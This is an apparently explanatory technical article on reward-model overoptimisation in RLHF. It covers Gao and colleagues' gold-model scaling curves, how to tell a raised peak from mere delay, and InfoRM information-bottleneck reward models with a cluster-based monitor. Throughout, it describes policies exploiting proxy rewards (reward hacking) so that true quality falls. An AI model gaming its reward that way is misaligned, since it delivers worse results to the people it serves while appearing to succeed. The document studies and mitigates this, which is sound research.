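# Regularising reward models against overoptimisation

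## Reward models and the overoptimisation curve

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on human judgements of their output. It suits tasks in which people can tell a good response from a bad one but cannot write down a rule for the difference. Annotators compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The language model, called the policy, then trains to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The reference policy is the language model as it was before this training.

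The reward model's score, or proxy reward, stands in for true quality, which nobody can measure at every training step. The two usually rise together early in training, but later the proxy reward often keeps rising while true quality falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Some remedies change the reward model or its scores but not the policy's training algorithm. Many of these are regularisers, which are extra terms or constraints in training that favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. A regulariser might raise the highest true quality that training can reach, or it might only delay or soften the decline that follows. The second effect is much less useful to anyone who can stop training before the decline.

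### From preference pairs to a score

A preference pair consists of a prompt x and two responses, one of which an annotator has marked as better. Write y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the rejected one. Most reward models turn such choices into scores with a model of paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a number r and sets the probability that the first of two responses wins at e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂). Dividing top and bottom by e^r₁ leaves a function of the difference alone:

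P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training then looks for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices most probable. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, derives the resulting Bradley-Terry loss for one pair:

L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Suppose the reward model gives the preferred response 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The gap is 0.8, the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is σ(0.8) = 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is −(1 − 0.69) = −0.31, so gradient descent raises the preferred score and lowers the rejected one, with a gradient magnitude of 0.31 for each. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.31, the loss 1.17 and the gradient magnitude 0.69. A model that cannot tell the responses apart has a gap of zero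 and a chance-level loss of log 2, or 0.693.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. Scores of 11.2 and 10.4 would give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4, so nothing in the training fixes the zero point. The loss also never reaches zero. It is 0.018 at a gap of 4 and keeps falling as the gap grows, so training continues to push apart the scores of pairs that the model already ranks correctly, though more and more weakly.

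The network that computes r is usually a language model. At each token it computes a hidden state, a vector of activations that it would normally use to predict the next token. Developers add a scalar head, a small linear layer that takes the hidden state at the last token of the response and returns one number. The Bradley-Terry loss trains the head and usually the layers beneath it. According to Lambert, developers commonly make a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting, and most reward models are trained with this standard loss and no further regularisation.

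### Two ways to optimise against the score

The simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses to a prompt from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. No weights change, and a larger n means stronger optimisation.

Reinforcement learning does change the weights. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of responses that scored better than expected. In most of the experiments on overoptimisation that algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. The usual objective, for a policy π and a reference policy π₀, is

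maximise E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The second term penalises the policy π for drifting from the reference π₀. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL distance, is the average of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) over responses sampled from the policy. A policy identical to the reference has a KL distance of zero. If the policy has narrowed to a set of responses that are each ten times as likely as before, the KL distance is log 10, or about 2.3 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The name "KL distance" is common, although the divergence is not symmetric and so is not a true distance.

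If the policy could take any form, this objective would have an exact solution, in which π(y|x) is proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/λ). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) starts from this solution. With λ at 0.1, one extra point of proxy reward multiplies a response's relative odds by e^10, about 22,000. A one-point error therefore matters far more in responses the reward model scores highly than in those it scores badly.

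Best-of-n also has a KL distance, given by log n − (n − 1)/n. This is 1.4 nats for ten samples and 5.9 for a thousand. Both methods can therefore be plotted against KL distance, although they use it very differently.

### The gold-model simulation

Measuring overoptimisation with human judges would take a great many labels, since the effects are small and every curve needs many points. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's work on the instruction-following model InstructGPT. They treated the score from this "gold" model, the gold reward, as the truth.

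A policy wrote 100,000 pairs of responses to a broad range of instructions, and the gold model marked the response with the higher gold reward in each pair. The experimenters held back a tenth of these synthetic comparisons for validation and trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, once with PPO and once with best-of-n, and tracked the proxy and gold scores. Because the Bradley-Terry loss does not fix the zero point of the reward, they shifted every reward model's scores so that the reference policy averaged zero. They set the KL penalty to zero in the main PPO runs.

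One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the sample with the highest proxy reward out of 10 was "A sponge", which had a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was a muddled sentence about a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was an answer about potholes, and the gold reward was back up to 0.55. Rewards on single prompts fluctuate like this, and the smooth curve appears only in averages over many prompts.

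### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues plotted the average gold reward R against d, the square root of the KL distance, and found that two short formulas fit:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b log d)

The coefficient a controls how fast each curve rises, and b controls how much it bends downward. When both are positive, the curve rises to a single peak, whose position and height depend only on a and b, and then falls until the policy is worse than the reference policy it started from. The proxy reward instead keeps growing roughly in proportion to d, though the experimenters never found a formula for it that satisfied them.

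Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it still fit when they later collected samples up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. This was a harder test than they gave the formula for reinforcement learning. That formula has a known flaw, an infinite slope at d = 0, but they kept it because the alternatives extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter. It has since held up in a rather different setting, where Rafailov and colleagues studied methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model, and used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold reward. Its error was half that of a quadratic in KL distance, but a quadratic in d did about as well, so the logarithm itself is not firmly established. The square root is not a general law either. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits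 of Language Model Alignment*, derive an exact expression for the best possible gain in the reward that the policy actually optimises, and it is not proportional to the square root of KL distance.

The coefficients changed smoothly with reward-model size, roughly as the logarithm of the parameter count. In reinforcement learning, the same value of *a* fit every size, and only *b* fell as the reward model grew. On that fit, a larger reward model helps only by making the curve bend less.

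Gao and colleagues' interpretation of the two coefficients suggests what regularisation could achieve. If the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then selecting for a high proxy reward partly selects for noise. The expected gain in gold reward is the proxy gain times Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)), so if the variances are equal, two points of proxy reward bring one point of gold. Noise of this kind can slow the rise in gold reward but cannot make it fall. They suggest that the fall may come from the reward model failing outside its training distribution. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. They expect b to reflect mostly this second failure, though their experiments did not isolate it. If they are right, a method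 that only reduces noise should affect a, and only a method that makes the reward model more reliable on unfamiliar responses should affect b.

More data also raised gold rewards and reduced overoptimisation, but the coefficients showed no clear trend. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size stayed close to chance. Averaged over sizes, 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.686, just below the 0.693 expected from random guessing. Four passes over the same 2,000 gave 0.684 and no gain in gold reward, whereas one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655 and a clear gain. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) have since repeated the design at a larger scale, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They propose the law for data size that the original work lacked.

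Increasing the policy's size from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters had surprisingly little effect on overoptimisation. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL distance, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold rewards.

The choice of optimiser mattered more. PPO used far more KL distance than best-of-n for the same change in either score, so Gao and colleagues warned against using KL distance to compare the two. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found the same ordering in safety and summarisation tasks, where best-of-n came close to the theoretical maximum reward per unit of KL distance and PPO fell well short. The two methods look much more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward instead, and PPO reaches a higher peak.

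Gao and colleagues found that adding the KL penalty back raised the proxy reward at a given KL distance but did not change the gold reward, so in effect the penalty only stopped training early. Lambert, however, writes that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL distance. Gao and colleagues caution that their finding may be sensitive to hyperparameters, and the question is best regarded as open.

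### What a learned gold model can and cannot show

In the simulation, an experimenter can easily measure the "true" reward at every step of every run, which isn't possible with human feedback. The simulation is therefore useful for comparing two reward models under identical conditions, and it reveals the error that comes from fitting a limited network to a limited number of comparisons.

The weakness of this design is that the gold model is also a learned network, with the same kind of architecture as the proxies. If both reward confident phrasing that careful readers would not, optimisation will exploit this, both scores will rise, and the simulation will record an improvement. Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models among the reasons their results might not transfer. They also name a source of overoptimisation that the design omits, the mismatch between the labels people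 give and what they want. A falling gold curve is therefore stronger evidence of overoptimisation than a flat or rising one is of its absence.

Some evidence is closer to human judgement but more limited. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a preference dataset in half and trained one reward model on each part. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the reward model used for training stopped carrying over to the other. In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) use repeated human ratings of the same items instead of a gold model. They derive a gain of A√KL + B·KL, which has the same form as the best-of-n curve above, with A proportional to the covariance between proxy and human rating. The derivation holds only for small KL distances, and they tested it up to 0.10 nats, which is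 less than the 0.19 nats reached by best-of-two. Their results support the curve's early rise, but they make no claim about its later fall.

True reward does not always fall when the proxy is imperfect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simple counterexample of a proxy that equals true reward plus a constant. Its value is wrong everywhere, but it ranks every response correctly, so best-of-n under it cannot do systematic harm. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) works out conditions under which true reward rises and then falls, falls from the start, or falls and then recovers. The shape depends on where the proxy's errors lie relative to the responses that optimisation favours.

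A method acts on the reward model if it changes the model's network, its training loss, or the score it passes to the optimiser. The main alternatives are KL penalties, which keep the policy near its reference; ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models; and weight averaging, which merges the parameters of several trained networks into one.

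## What counts as moving the peak and what counts as delay

A paper may describe a method as mitigating overoptimisation when gold reward falls later or less than it does without the method. At least five outcomes fit that description. The table compares a run with the method to a run without it.

| Outcome | Gold reward against KL distance | Gold reward against training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Higher peak | The maximum is higher | The maximum is higher |
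| Later peak | Same maximum, at a larger KL distance | Same maximum, usually after more steps |
| Slower travel | No change | Same maximum, after more steps |
| Slower decline | Same peak, then a shallower fall | Same peak, then a shallower fall |
| Censored run | The curve ends before any fall | The curve ends before any fall |

Only a higher peak improves the best policy that training can produce. For a developer who stops at the peak, a later peak or slower progress towards it means more training for a policy of the same quality. A slower decline helps when quality is hard to measure, because it widens the stopping window, the stretch of training in which gold reward stays close to its peak. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) claims this benefit for its bounded reward, Preference as Reward, and acknowledges that the method does little to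 improve the win rate of the best checkpoint.

### The peak of each fitted curve

The best-of-n curve is R(d) = ad − bd², where d is the square root of the KL distance. Its slope, a − 2bd, reaches zero at the peak, which gives

position: d = a / 2b

height: R = a² / 4b

The curve returns to zero, the level of the reference policy, at d = a/b, twice as far out as the peak. (One plot caption in Gao and colleagues gives a/2b as the maximum gold reward, but that is the position of the maximum.)

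Take an original curve with a = 1 and b = 0.25, and two altered versions of it:

| Curve | a | b | Peak position (d) | Peak height | R at d = 1 | R at d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.25 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Improved | 1 | 0.20 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Delayed | 0.8 | 0.16 | 2.5 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Lowering b alone raises the peak by a quarter, which is a real gain. The delayed curve has the same maximum as the original and lies below it until d reaches about 2.2. At d = 4, the original has lost everything it gained, but the delayed curve is still at 0.64, so an experimenter who compared only the final policies would report a large improvement. In best-of-n terms, the original peaks at about 147 samples per prompt and the delayed curve at about 1,400, so the method would need nearly ten times as many samples to reach the same quality.

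Pure delay by a factor k replaces d with d/k, which turns a into a/k and b into b/k². Because pure delay lowers b, a lower b is not evidence of a higher peak. The quantity to compare is a²/b, which pure delay leaves unchanged.

The formula for reinforcement learning, R(d) = d(a − b log d), has the slope a − b log d − b. Setting this to zero gives log d = a/b − 1, and so

position: d = e^(a/b − 1)

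height: R = b · e^(a/b − 1)

Here the position of the peak is very sensitive to b. With a = 1, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the peak gold reward by about a third, from 1.36 to 1.79, but moves the peak from a KL distance of 7.4 nats to 20 nats, so an experimenter might have to train far longer to see the benefit. All curves with the same a have a gold reward of a at one nat, so a lower b raises the peak only if the peak lies beyond one nat.

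Gao and colleagues use this formula to estimate the effect of fresh preference data. If developers split training into k rounds and train a new reward model for each, the peak would be k times as far out and k times as high, provided that the coefficients stay the same and the values of d add up across rounds. Gao and colleagues did not test this calculation, and they expect it to fail once the rounds become too short.

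Both formulas have only two coefficients, so the position and height of the peak determine the whole curve. For example, best-of-n reward stays within 10% of its maximum from 0.68 to 1.32 times the peak's distance, which on the original curve is already a wide range, from about 17 samples to about 2,800. If a method slowed the decline without changing the peak, either formula would fit its results only approximately, so anyone looking for a slower decline needs the measured points as well as the fitted coefficients.

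### Steps, KL distance and sample counts

In the PPO runs of Gao and colleagues without a KL penalty, KL distance grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. A method that halved the growth rate of d would double the number of steps before the peak without changing anything else. Such differences can also be unintended. Gao and colleagues' larger policy covered less KL distance than the smaller one in the same number of steps, although both peaked at almost the same KL distance, so it would seem to resist overoptimisation for longer on a plot against steps. Papers that show gold reward against steps or training examples need to include a plot of KL distance against steps, so that readers can see whether the policy is just moving more slowly.

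Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways that increase KL distance but affect neither the proxy reward nor the true reward. A method that caused more of these changes would move the peak to a higher KL distance without changing the reward model's accuracy. The same KL distance can also come with different amounts of overoptimisation. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes training with an objective that favours varied output and has no penalty for leaving the reference policy. At similar KL distances, a policy with 2.8 billion parameters overoptimised severely, while policies with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters did not collapse immediately. Comparisons of peak position therefore make sense only for the same policy and optimiser. These problems affect the height of the peak less.

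Best-of-n avoids most of them. Two reward models can score the same pool of responses, and as long as neither gives tied scores, the KL distance depends only on n. Aouad and colleagues add a second test. They take 8,192 responses per prompt from the reference policy, weight each by e^(r/λ), where r is its proxy reward and λ the KL coefficient, and compute the gold reward and KL distance of the weighted pool. This approximates the ideal result of KL-penalised reinforcement learning without training a policy. The measured KL distance cannot exceed log 8,192, or 9.0 nats, which it reaches when all the weight is on one response. If a new reward model beats the old one under PPO but not under either of these tests, its advantage probably comes from the optimisation process rather than better scores.

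Another approach is to train many policies and plot only where each one ends. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) trained a separate policy for each of several KL coefficients and plotted quality against KL distance. They ran each policy for 20,000 steps, which they found enough for convergence. This avoids the arbitrary choice of a single coefficient, which matters because two curves can cross. Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to a method that trains the policy directly on preference pairs. The penalty changed the curve of win rate against KL distance, and the penalised policy did worse than the standard one at small KL distances. Both policies still overoptimised, and a comparison at a single KL distance could have favoured either one.

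### Runs that end before the decline

Statisticians call an observation censored when the study ends before the event of interest occurs. A training run is censored if its gold reward is still rising or level at the last checkpoint, and its highest recorded value is then only a lower bound on the peak. In the experiments of Fu and colleagues, for example, Qwen3-4B-Base showed no evident collapse with or without their transform, so those runs cannot show whether the transform moves the peak.

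Censoring tends to penalise the better reward model, since its peak usually lies further out. Aouad and colleagues define the peak as the best gold reward on a grid that stops at n = 8,192, which is 8.0 nats. The original, improved and delayed curves above all peak within that range. A still better reward model, with a = 1 and b = 0.15, would peak at 11 nats with a gold reward of 1.67, but the highest reward on the grid would be 1.63. The error is small here because the curve is nearly flat near its peak, but it would grow as b fell further.

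Sparse checkpoints cause a similar error early in training. Rafailov and colleagues evaluated four intermediate checkpoints and a final one. Most of their runs with weak KL constraints did best within the first quarter of an epoch, so the true peak may have come between checkpoints.

Noise pushes the estimate the other way, because the best of several noisy measurements is usually too high. Fu and colleagues measured win rates on 256 test prompts, so a true win rate of 60% would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points. If five checkpoints near the peak had independent errors of that size, the best of them would overstate the peak by about 3.5 points on average. The actual bias should be smaller, because every checkpoint answers the same prompts. Even so, a method that only widens the stopping window can appear to raise the peak slightly, because more checkpoints near the peak make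 a lucky measurement more likely. Choosing the checkpoint on one set of prompts and reporting its quality on another removes this bias.

Even a clear decline may not show where the peak is, because true reward could rise again. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* states a theorem that average true reward under best-of-n has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward. This is too strong as stated. Suppose responses are ranked by proxy reward, and true reward is 1 in the bottom half, 0 in most of the top half, 1 again in the top thousandth, and 0 in the top millionth. Average true reward is then 0.50 for one sample, 0.01 for ten, 0.99 for ten thousand and almost zero for ten million, so it has two turning points. The theorem does hold for best-of-n if true reward rises and then falls only once along the proxy ranking. The averaged curves of Gao and colleagues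 look like that case, but the range tested still limits any claim about the highest peak.

### Three changes that leave the outcome the same

Some changes to the proxy reward provably don't affect which response best-of-n picks or which policy is best under a KL penalty. Knowing which changes these are narrows down where a method's benefit could come from.

**A strictly increasing transform does not affect best-of-n.** A transform f is strictly increasing if f(r₁) > f(r₂) whenever r₁ > r₂, and f may differ between prompts. The response with the highest score before the transform still has the highest score after it, so best-of-n keeps the same response in every draw and the gold-reward curve is identical at every n. A sigmoid is strictly increasing, but a hard cap is not, because it gives all responses above the cap the same score.

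Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty does not have this invariance, because its optimal policy depends on the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order. The gaps matter less as the penalty weakens. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) considers smooth, strictly increasing transforms of a response's rank among reference responses, with a finite value and a non-zero slope at the top rank. It argues that the optimal policies under any two such transforms converge as the KL coefficient approaches zero, with both concentrating on the top-ranked responses.

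**Adding a constant for each prompt does not affect the KL-regularised optimum.** Replace r(x, y) with r(x, y) + c(x). For a given prompt, the objective becomes

E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀) + c(x)

The last term is the same for every policy, so it does not change which policy maximises the objective, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves. The Bradley-Terry loss does not fix the reward's zero point either, so c(x) is arbitrary.

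The constant does matter if the scores then go through a nonlinear transform, as Wang and colleagues emphasise. A sigmoid turns scores of 1.2 and 0.4 into 0.77 and 0.60, a gap of 0.17. Adding ten to both scores first shrinks that gap to about 0.00002. The zero point therefore has to be chosen deliberately when the transform is bounded.

**Multiplying the reward is equivalent to changing the KL coefficient.** For any positive number m,

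E[m · r] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀) = m · (E[r] − (λ/m) · KL(π ‖ π₀))

Doubling every score has the same effect as halving λ, because multiplying the whole objective by a constant does not change which policy is best. A developer who tries every value of λ will therefore trace the same curve of gold reward against KL distance, whatever the scale of the scores. But comparing two reward models at the same λ partly compares their scales.

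A method that only shifts or rescales a reward model's finished scores by fixed amounts cannot improve the ranking of responses, so it cannot raise the best-of-n peak. If it helps in reinforcement learning, the benefit must come from the optimisation process or from trade-offs at a finite KL distance. PPO, for example, trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward, and Fu and colleagues suggest that very large rewards make this prediction unstable. Rewards that barely vary can also slow learning. Gao and colleagues expected rescaling to have little effect on their PPO runs because the update rule they used, Adam, largely cancels the scale of the loss.

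Scaling scores differently between prompts creates a trade-off at finite KL distance. Doubling the scores for one prompt and halving them for another gives each its own effective KL coefficient. The ranking within each prompt stays the same, but the policy moves further on the first prompt and less on the second. Average gold reward may rise if the first had more room for improvement. Nonlinear transforms can redistribute KL distance in the same way, and Wang and colleagues designed theirs to favour prompts on which the policy still does badly.

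These proofs don't cover penalties applied while the reward model is training. Even a penalty on only the size or centre of the scores changes the gradients used to train the network, so it may also change how the model ranks responses. Scoring the same responses with reward models trained with and without the penalty shows whether the ranking changed.

### A reward model too flat to move the policy

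Suppose a regulariser shrinks every score to a tenth of its previous size and the developer keeps the same KL coefficient. The policy barely leaves the reference, and gold reward rises slightly and does not decline. If the absence of a decline were the only criterion, this regulariser would count as a complete success despite the small gain.

Dividing the reward model's scores by ten has the same effect as multiplying the KL coefficient λ by ten. If the scores for each prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s under the reference policy, the optimal policy lies at a KL distance of s²/(2λ²). Suppose s is 0.5, λ is 0.1, and gold reward follows the original curve from the worked example. Training then ends at 12.5 nats, well past the peak, with a gold reward of 0.41. Halving the scores moves the end point back to 3.1 nats, where gold reward is 0.99, and dividing them by ten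 moves it to 0.125 nats, where gold reward is 0.32. Halving the scores improves the final gold reward without changing the ranking, and doubling λ would give the same result.

By the definitions above, the run with the smallest scores is censored, so it is not evidence of a higher peak. That run also could not have shown a large gain. Aouad and colleagues prove that if gold rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, no policy at KL distance K can gain more than σ√(2K) on average. At 0.125 nats the limit is half a standard deviation, even with a perfect reward model. To find the peak, the developer has to lower λ until the policy reaches the same KL distance as before, or use best-of-n, where the smaller scale makes no difference.

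A flat gold reward curve can also mean that the reward model has lost information. In the extreme case, it gives every response the same score. If best-of-n then breaks ties at random, it returns a random sample from the reference policy, and gold reward stays at zero for every n. The KL distance is also zero, although the usual expression for it keeps growing with n. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) treats that expression as an upper bound. Because a reward model can avoid overoptimisation in this way without improving the policy, any comparison has to consider the height of the peak before the shape of the decline.

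A more useful reward model might be flat only where it is unreliable, giving equal scores to the strange responses that an unregularised model would overrate. Best-of-n would then choose among those responses at random instead of picking the worst of them, and gold reward could level off where it used to fall. The decline would really be slower, when measured against KL distance as well as against steps. The peak could also be higher if the reward model still ranked good responses correctly beyond the old maximum.

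Published runs show that stable training can coincide with a small KL distance. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* reports that the 6.9-billion-parameter policy stayed stable under ordinary KL-constrained training while moving only a small KL distance. Rafailov and colleagues found a similar combination with IPO, a direct method that trains towards a fixed margin. IPO seemed less prone to overoptimisation than the two alternatives they tested, but it also generally ended at a smaller KL distance for the same KL coefficient, which may explain some of its apparent robustness.

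## Information-bottleneck reward models

A reward model would be safer to optimise against if it ignored differences between responses that annotators do not care about. Information-bottleneck reward models aim to do this by passing each response through a small, noisy internal representation. Training penalises the amount of information this representation keeps about the response. Details that do not help predict annotators' choices should then be lost, so the policy has fewer to exploit. Miao, Zhang and colleagues introduced the idea to RLHF in *InfoRM* (2024), which is also the name of their reward model.

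### Relevance as information

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose an annotator sees two responses in random order and picks one. Without other information, either is equally likely to win, so the uncertainty is log 2, or 0.693 nats. If the more polite response wins 70% of the time, knowing which one is more polite lowers the uncertainty to 0.611 nats, so politeness carries 0.082 nats of information about the choice. A feature unrelated to the choice carries none, and no set of features can carry more than 0.693 nats.

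Write X for the text of the prompt and responses, Y for the annotator's choice, and S for the representation that the reward model computes from the text. InfoRM's objective is to maximise

I(S; Y) − β · I(X; S | Y)

The first term is the information that S carries about the choice. The second is the information that S carries about the text beyond what the choice reveals, which the objective penalises with weight β.

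Because the model computes S from the text alone, I(X; S | Y) equals I(X; S) − I(S; Y). The objective is therefore the same as

(1 + β) · I(S; Y) − β · I(X; S)

This form penalises all the information in S, relevant or not, and relevant information survives only because the first term outweighs the penalty. Miao and colleagues drop the extra β · I(S; Y) to get a simpler lower bound. At their chosen β of 0.1, dropping the term has the same effect as keeping it and raising β to 0.11.

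### The training loss

Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for long texts, so training uses a bound on each. For I(S; Y), a small network predicts the choice from S, and the log probability it gives to the correct choice provides a lower bound. For I(X; S), the upper bound is the average KL divergence of the model's representations from a fixed distribution, here a standard normal.

To score a response, the language model first computes its hidden state. A linear layer, the last part of the encoder, turns the hidden state into a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each coordinate of S. The model draws noise ε from a standard normal distribution and sets

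s = μ + σ · ε

A second small network, the decoder g, turns s into the reward. Keeping the noise as a separate input lets gradients flow back through μ and σ to the language model.

For one coordinate, the KL divergence from the standard normal is

KL = ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)

A coordinate with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 costs nothing, but it is pure noise. A mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 cost ½ (1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386), or 0.82 nats. The full loss for a preference pair adds up this cost over all coordinates of both responses:

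L = −log σ(g(s⁺) − g(s⁻)) + β (KL⁺ + KL⁻)

In the first term σ is the sigmoid function, as in the Bradley-Terry loss, and not a standard deviation.

Suppose that one coordinate has a mean of 1 for preferred responses and −1 for rejected ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that the decoder returns it unchanged as the reward. The Bradley-Terry part of the loss averages about 0.15, compared with 0.69 at chance. The two KL terms total 1.64 nats, which adds 0.16 to the loss at β = 0.1. The total loss is about 0.32, still well below 0.69, so training favours keeping the coordinate. If the coordinate encoded something unrelated to the choice, it would add the same 0.16 without improving the predictions, and training would push it back towards pure noise.

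### Results against a gold model

Miao and colleagues first tested InfoRM in a simulation modelled on that of Gao and colleagues. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the open Pythia family, and the proxy reward models were Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The gold model was a reward model built on Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot. All the data came from AlpacaFarm, a dataset for simulating human feedback. After training on 10,000 demonstrations, the policy generated two responses to each of 20,000 instructions, and the gold model ranked them. In a second version of the data, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. They then trained the policy with PPO for one pass over another 20,000 instructions.

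The baselines were a standard reward model, the same model with a KL penalty, and an ensemble that combined its members' average score with a measure of their disagreement. With the standard 1.4-billion-parameter proxy, gold reward fell late in training while proxy reward kept rising, and flipped labels made this much worse. With InfoRM, gold reward was still rising when the runs ended, with or without flipped labels, so its peak is unknown.

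Several of the other comparisons use the gold reward at the end of training. With noisy labels, switching to InfoRM raised the final gold reward more than enlarging the standard proxy did, and InfoRM also improved with size. When PPO used instructions from Flan, a collection outside the reward models' training data, InfoRM still performed fairly well, while the standard model deteriorated. But comparing final rewards favours InfoRM if the standard run has already passed its peak.

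A more informative comparison varied the strength of the KL penalty, and InfoRM did better than the standard model at every setting. Raising the KL coefficient to 0.001 stabilised the standard model, but raising it further sharply reduced its final gold reward. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty works like early stopping. If so, the standard model's best-tuned run should end near its peak gold reward, and InfoRM's better result would suggest that InfoRM has a higher peak. Later experiments with larger models weaken this inference.

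### Results on human preferences

To test on human data, Miao and colleagues used Vicuna-7B as both the starting policy and the base for the reward models. They trained one set of models on Anthropic's dialogue dataset, which has helpful and harmless parts, and another on Reddit summaries. GPT-4 then compared the policies' responses, with each pair presented in both orders. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the InfoRM policy won and lost against each baseline at its best settings. The rest were ties.

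| Opponent | Helpful | Harmless | AlpacaFarm | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 54.5 – 12.0 | 54.2 – 13.3 | 45.1 – 23.5 | 70.4 – 11.6 |
| Standard with KL penalty | 49.0 – 19.5 | 44.3 – 11.4 | 38.5 – 26.3 | 68.6 – 9.8 |
| Ensemble | 43.1 – 23.8 | 49.3 – 15.9 | 37.3 – 24.9 | 61.4 – 10.5 |
| Weight averaging | 41.1 – 25.5 | 49.3 – 12.2 | 30.3 – 29.2 | 63.1 – 18.3 |

InfoRM performed best on every test set, but its lead was smallest on AlpacaFarm, the only one from outside the training distribution. There it beat weight averaging by about one percentage point. Combining InfoRM with an ensemble or with weight averaging worked better than using the ensemble or weight averaging alone.

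The win rate on harmless prompts was highest with β at 0.1 and 128 coordinates in S, the largest values in the grid that Miao and colleagues used for tuning. In a longer version of the work, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), Miao, Ding and colleagues tested larger values of β and again chose 0.1. Signs of overoptimisation returned late in training when compression was weaker, and they warn that the model may lose useful information when it is stronger.

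InfoRM also changes how the reward model ranks responses, not just the scale of its rewards. Its accuracy on held-out helpful pairs was 73.7%, compared with 73.6% for the standard model. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, it scored 46.9% and the standard model 40.6%. The 2025 extension repeated the comparison with four base models on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. InfoRM gained 3.8 percentage points with the weakest base model, Llama2-7B, and 1.2 with the strongest, Qwen2.5-7B. On pairs from the training distribution, the two newer base models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did very slightly worse with InfoRM. The theory predicts better accuracy on unfamiliar data and little change on familiar data, as these results show, although the benefit seems to shrink as the base model improves.

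### Detecting overoptimisation in the compressed space

Miao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to flag responses from overoptimised policies that were repetitive, needlessly cautious or off topic. Most of the flagged responses were outliers in S, far from the reference policy's responses. This connection was much weaker in a standard reward model's hidden states.

The Cluster Separation Index (CSI) quantifies this observation. The DBSCAN algorithm clusters the trained policy's responses by their position in S. The index multiplies the number of responses in each cluster by the distance from the cluster's centre to the nearest response of the reference policy, then adds up the results. If 100 responses form one cluster whose centre is 0.1 from the nearest reference response, the CSI is 10. If ten of them move to a second cluster whose centre is 5 from the nearest reference response, and the first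 centre stays where it is, the CSI rises to 59.

On Anthropic's helpful prompts, the CSI of a policy trained with the standard reward model jumped between steps 600 and 700, when outliers appeared. Miao and colleagues propose stopping training when the index changes by more than ten times its average earlier change. The published pseudocode may handle scattered outliers poorly. DBSCAN usually gives all isolated points the same label, and the code treats every label as a cluster, so it would average these points into one centre that might lie close to normal responses.

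The CSI is a monitor and does not change the reward model, so it can help a developer stop near the peak but cannot raise it. It measures distance from the reference policy rather than quality, so a policy that improved by writing very differently could also trigger it. The lower CSI of policies trained with InfoRM is only weak evidence that InfoRM works, because the index relies on InfoRM's own representation to find the errors.

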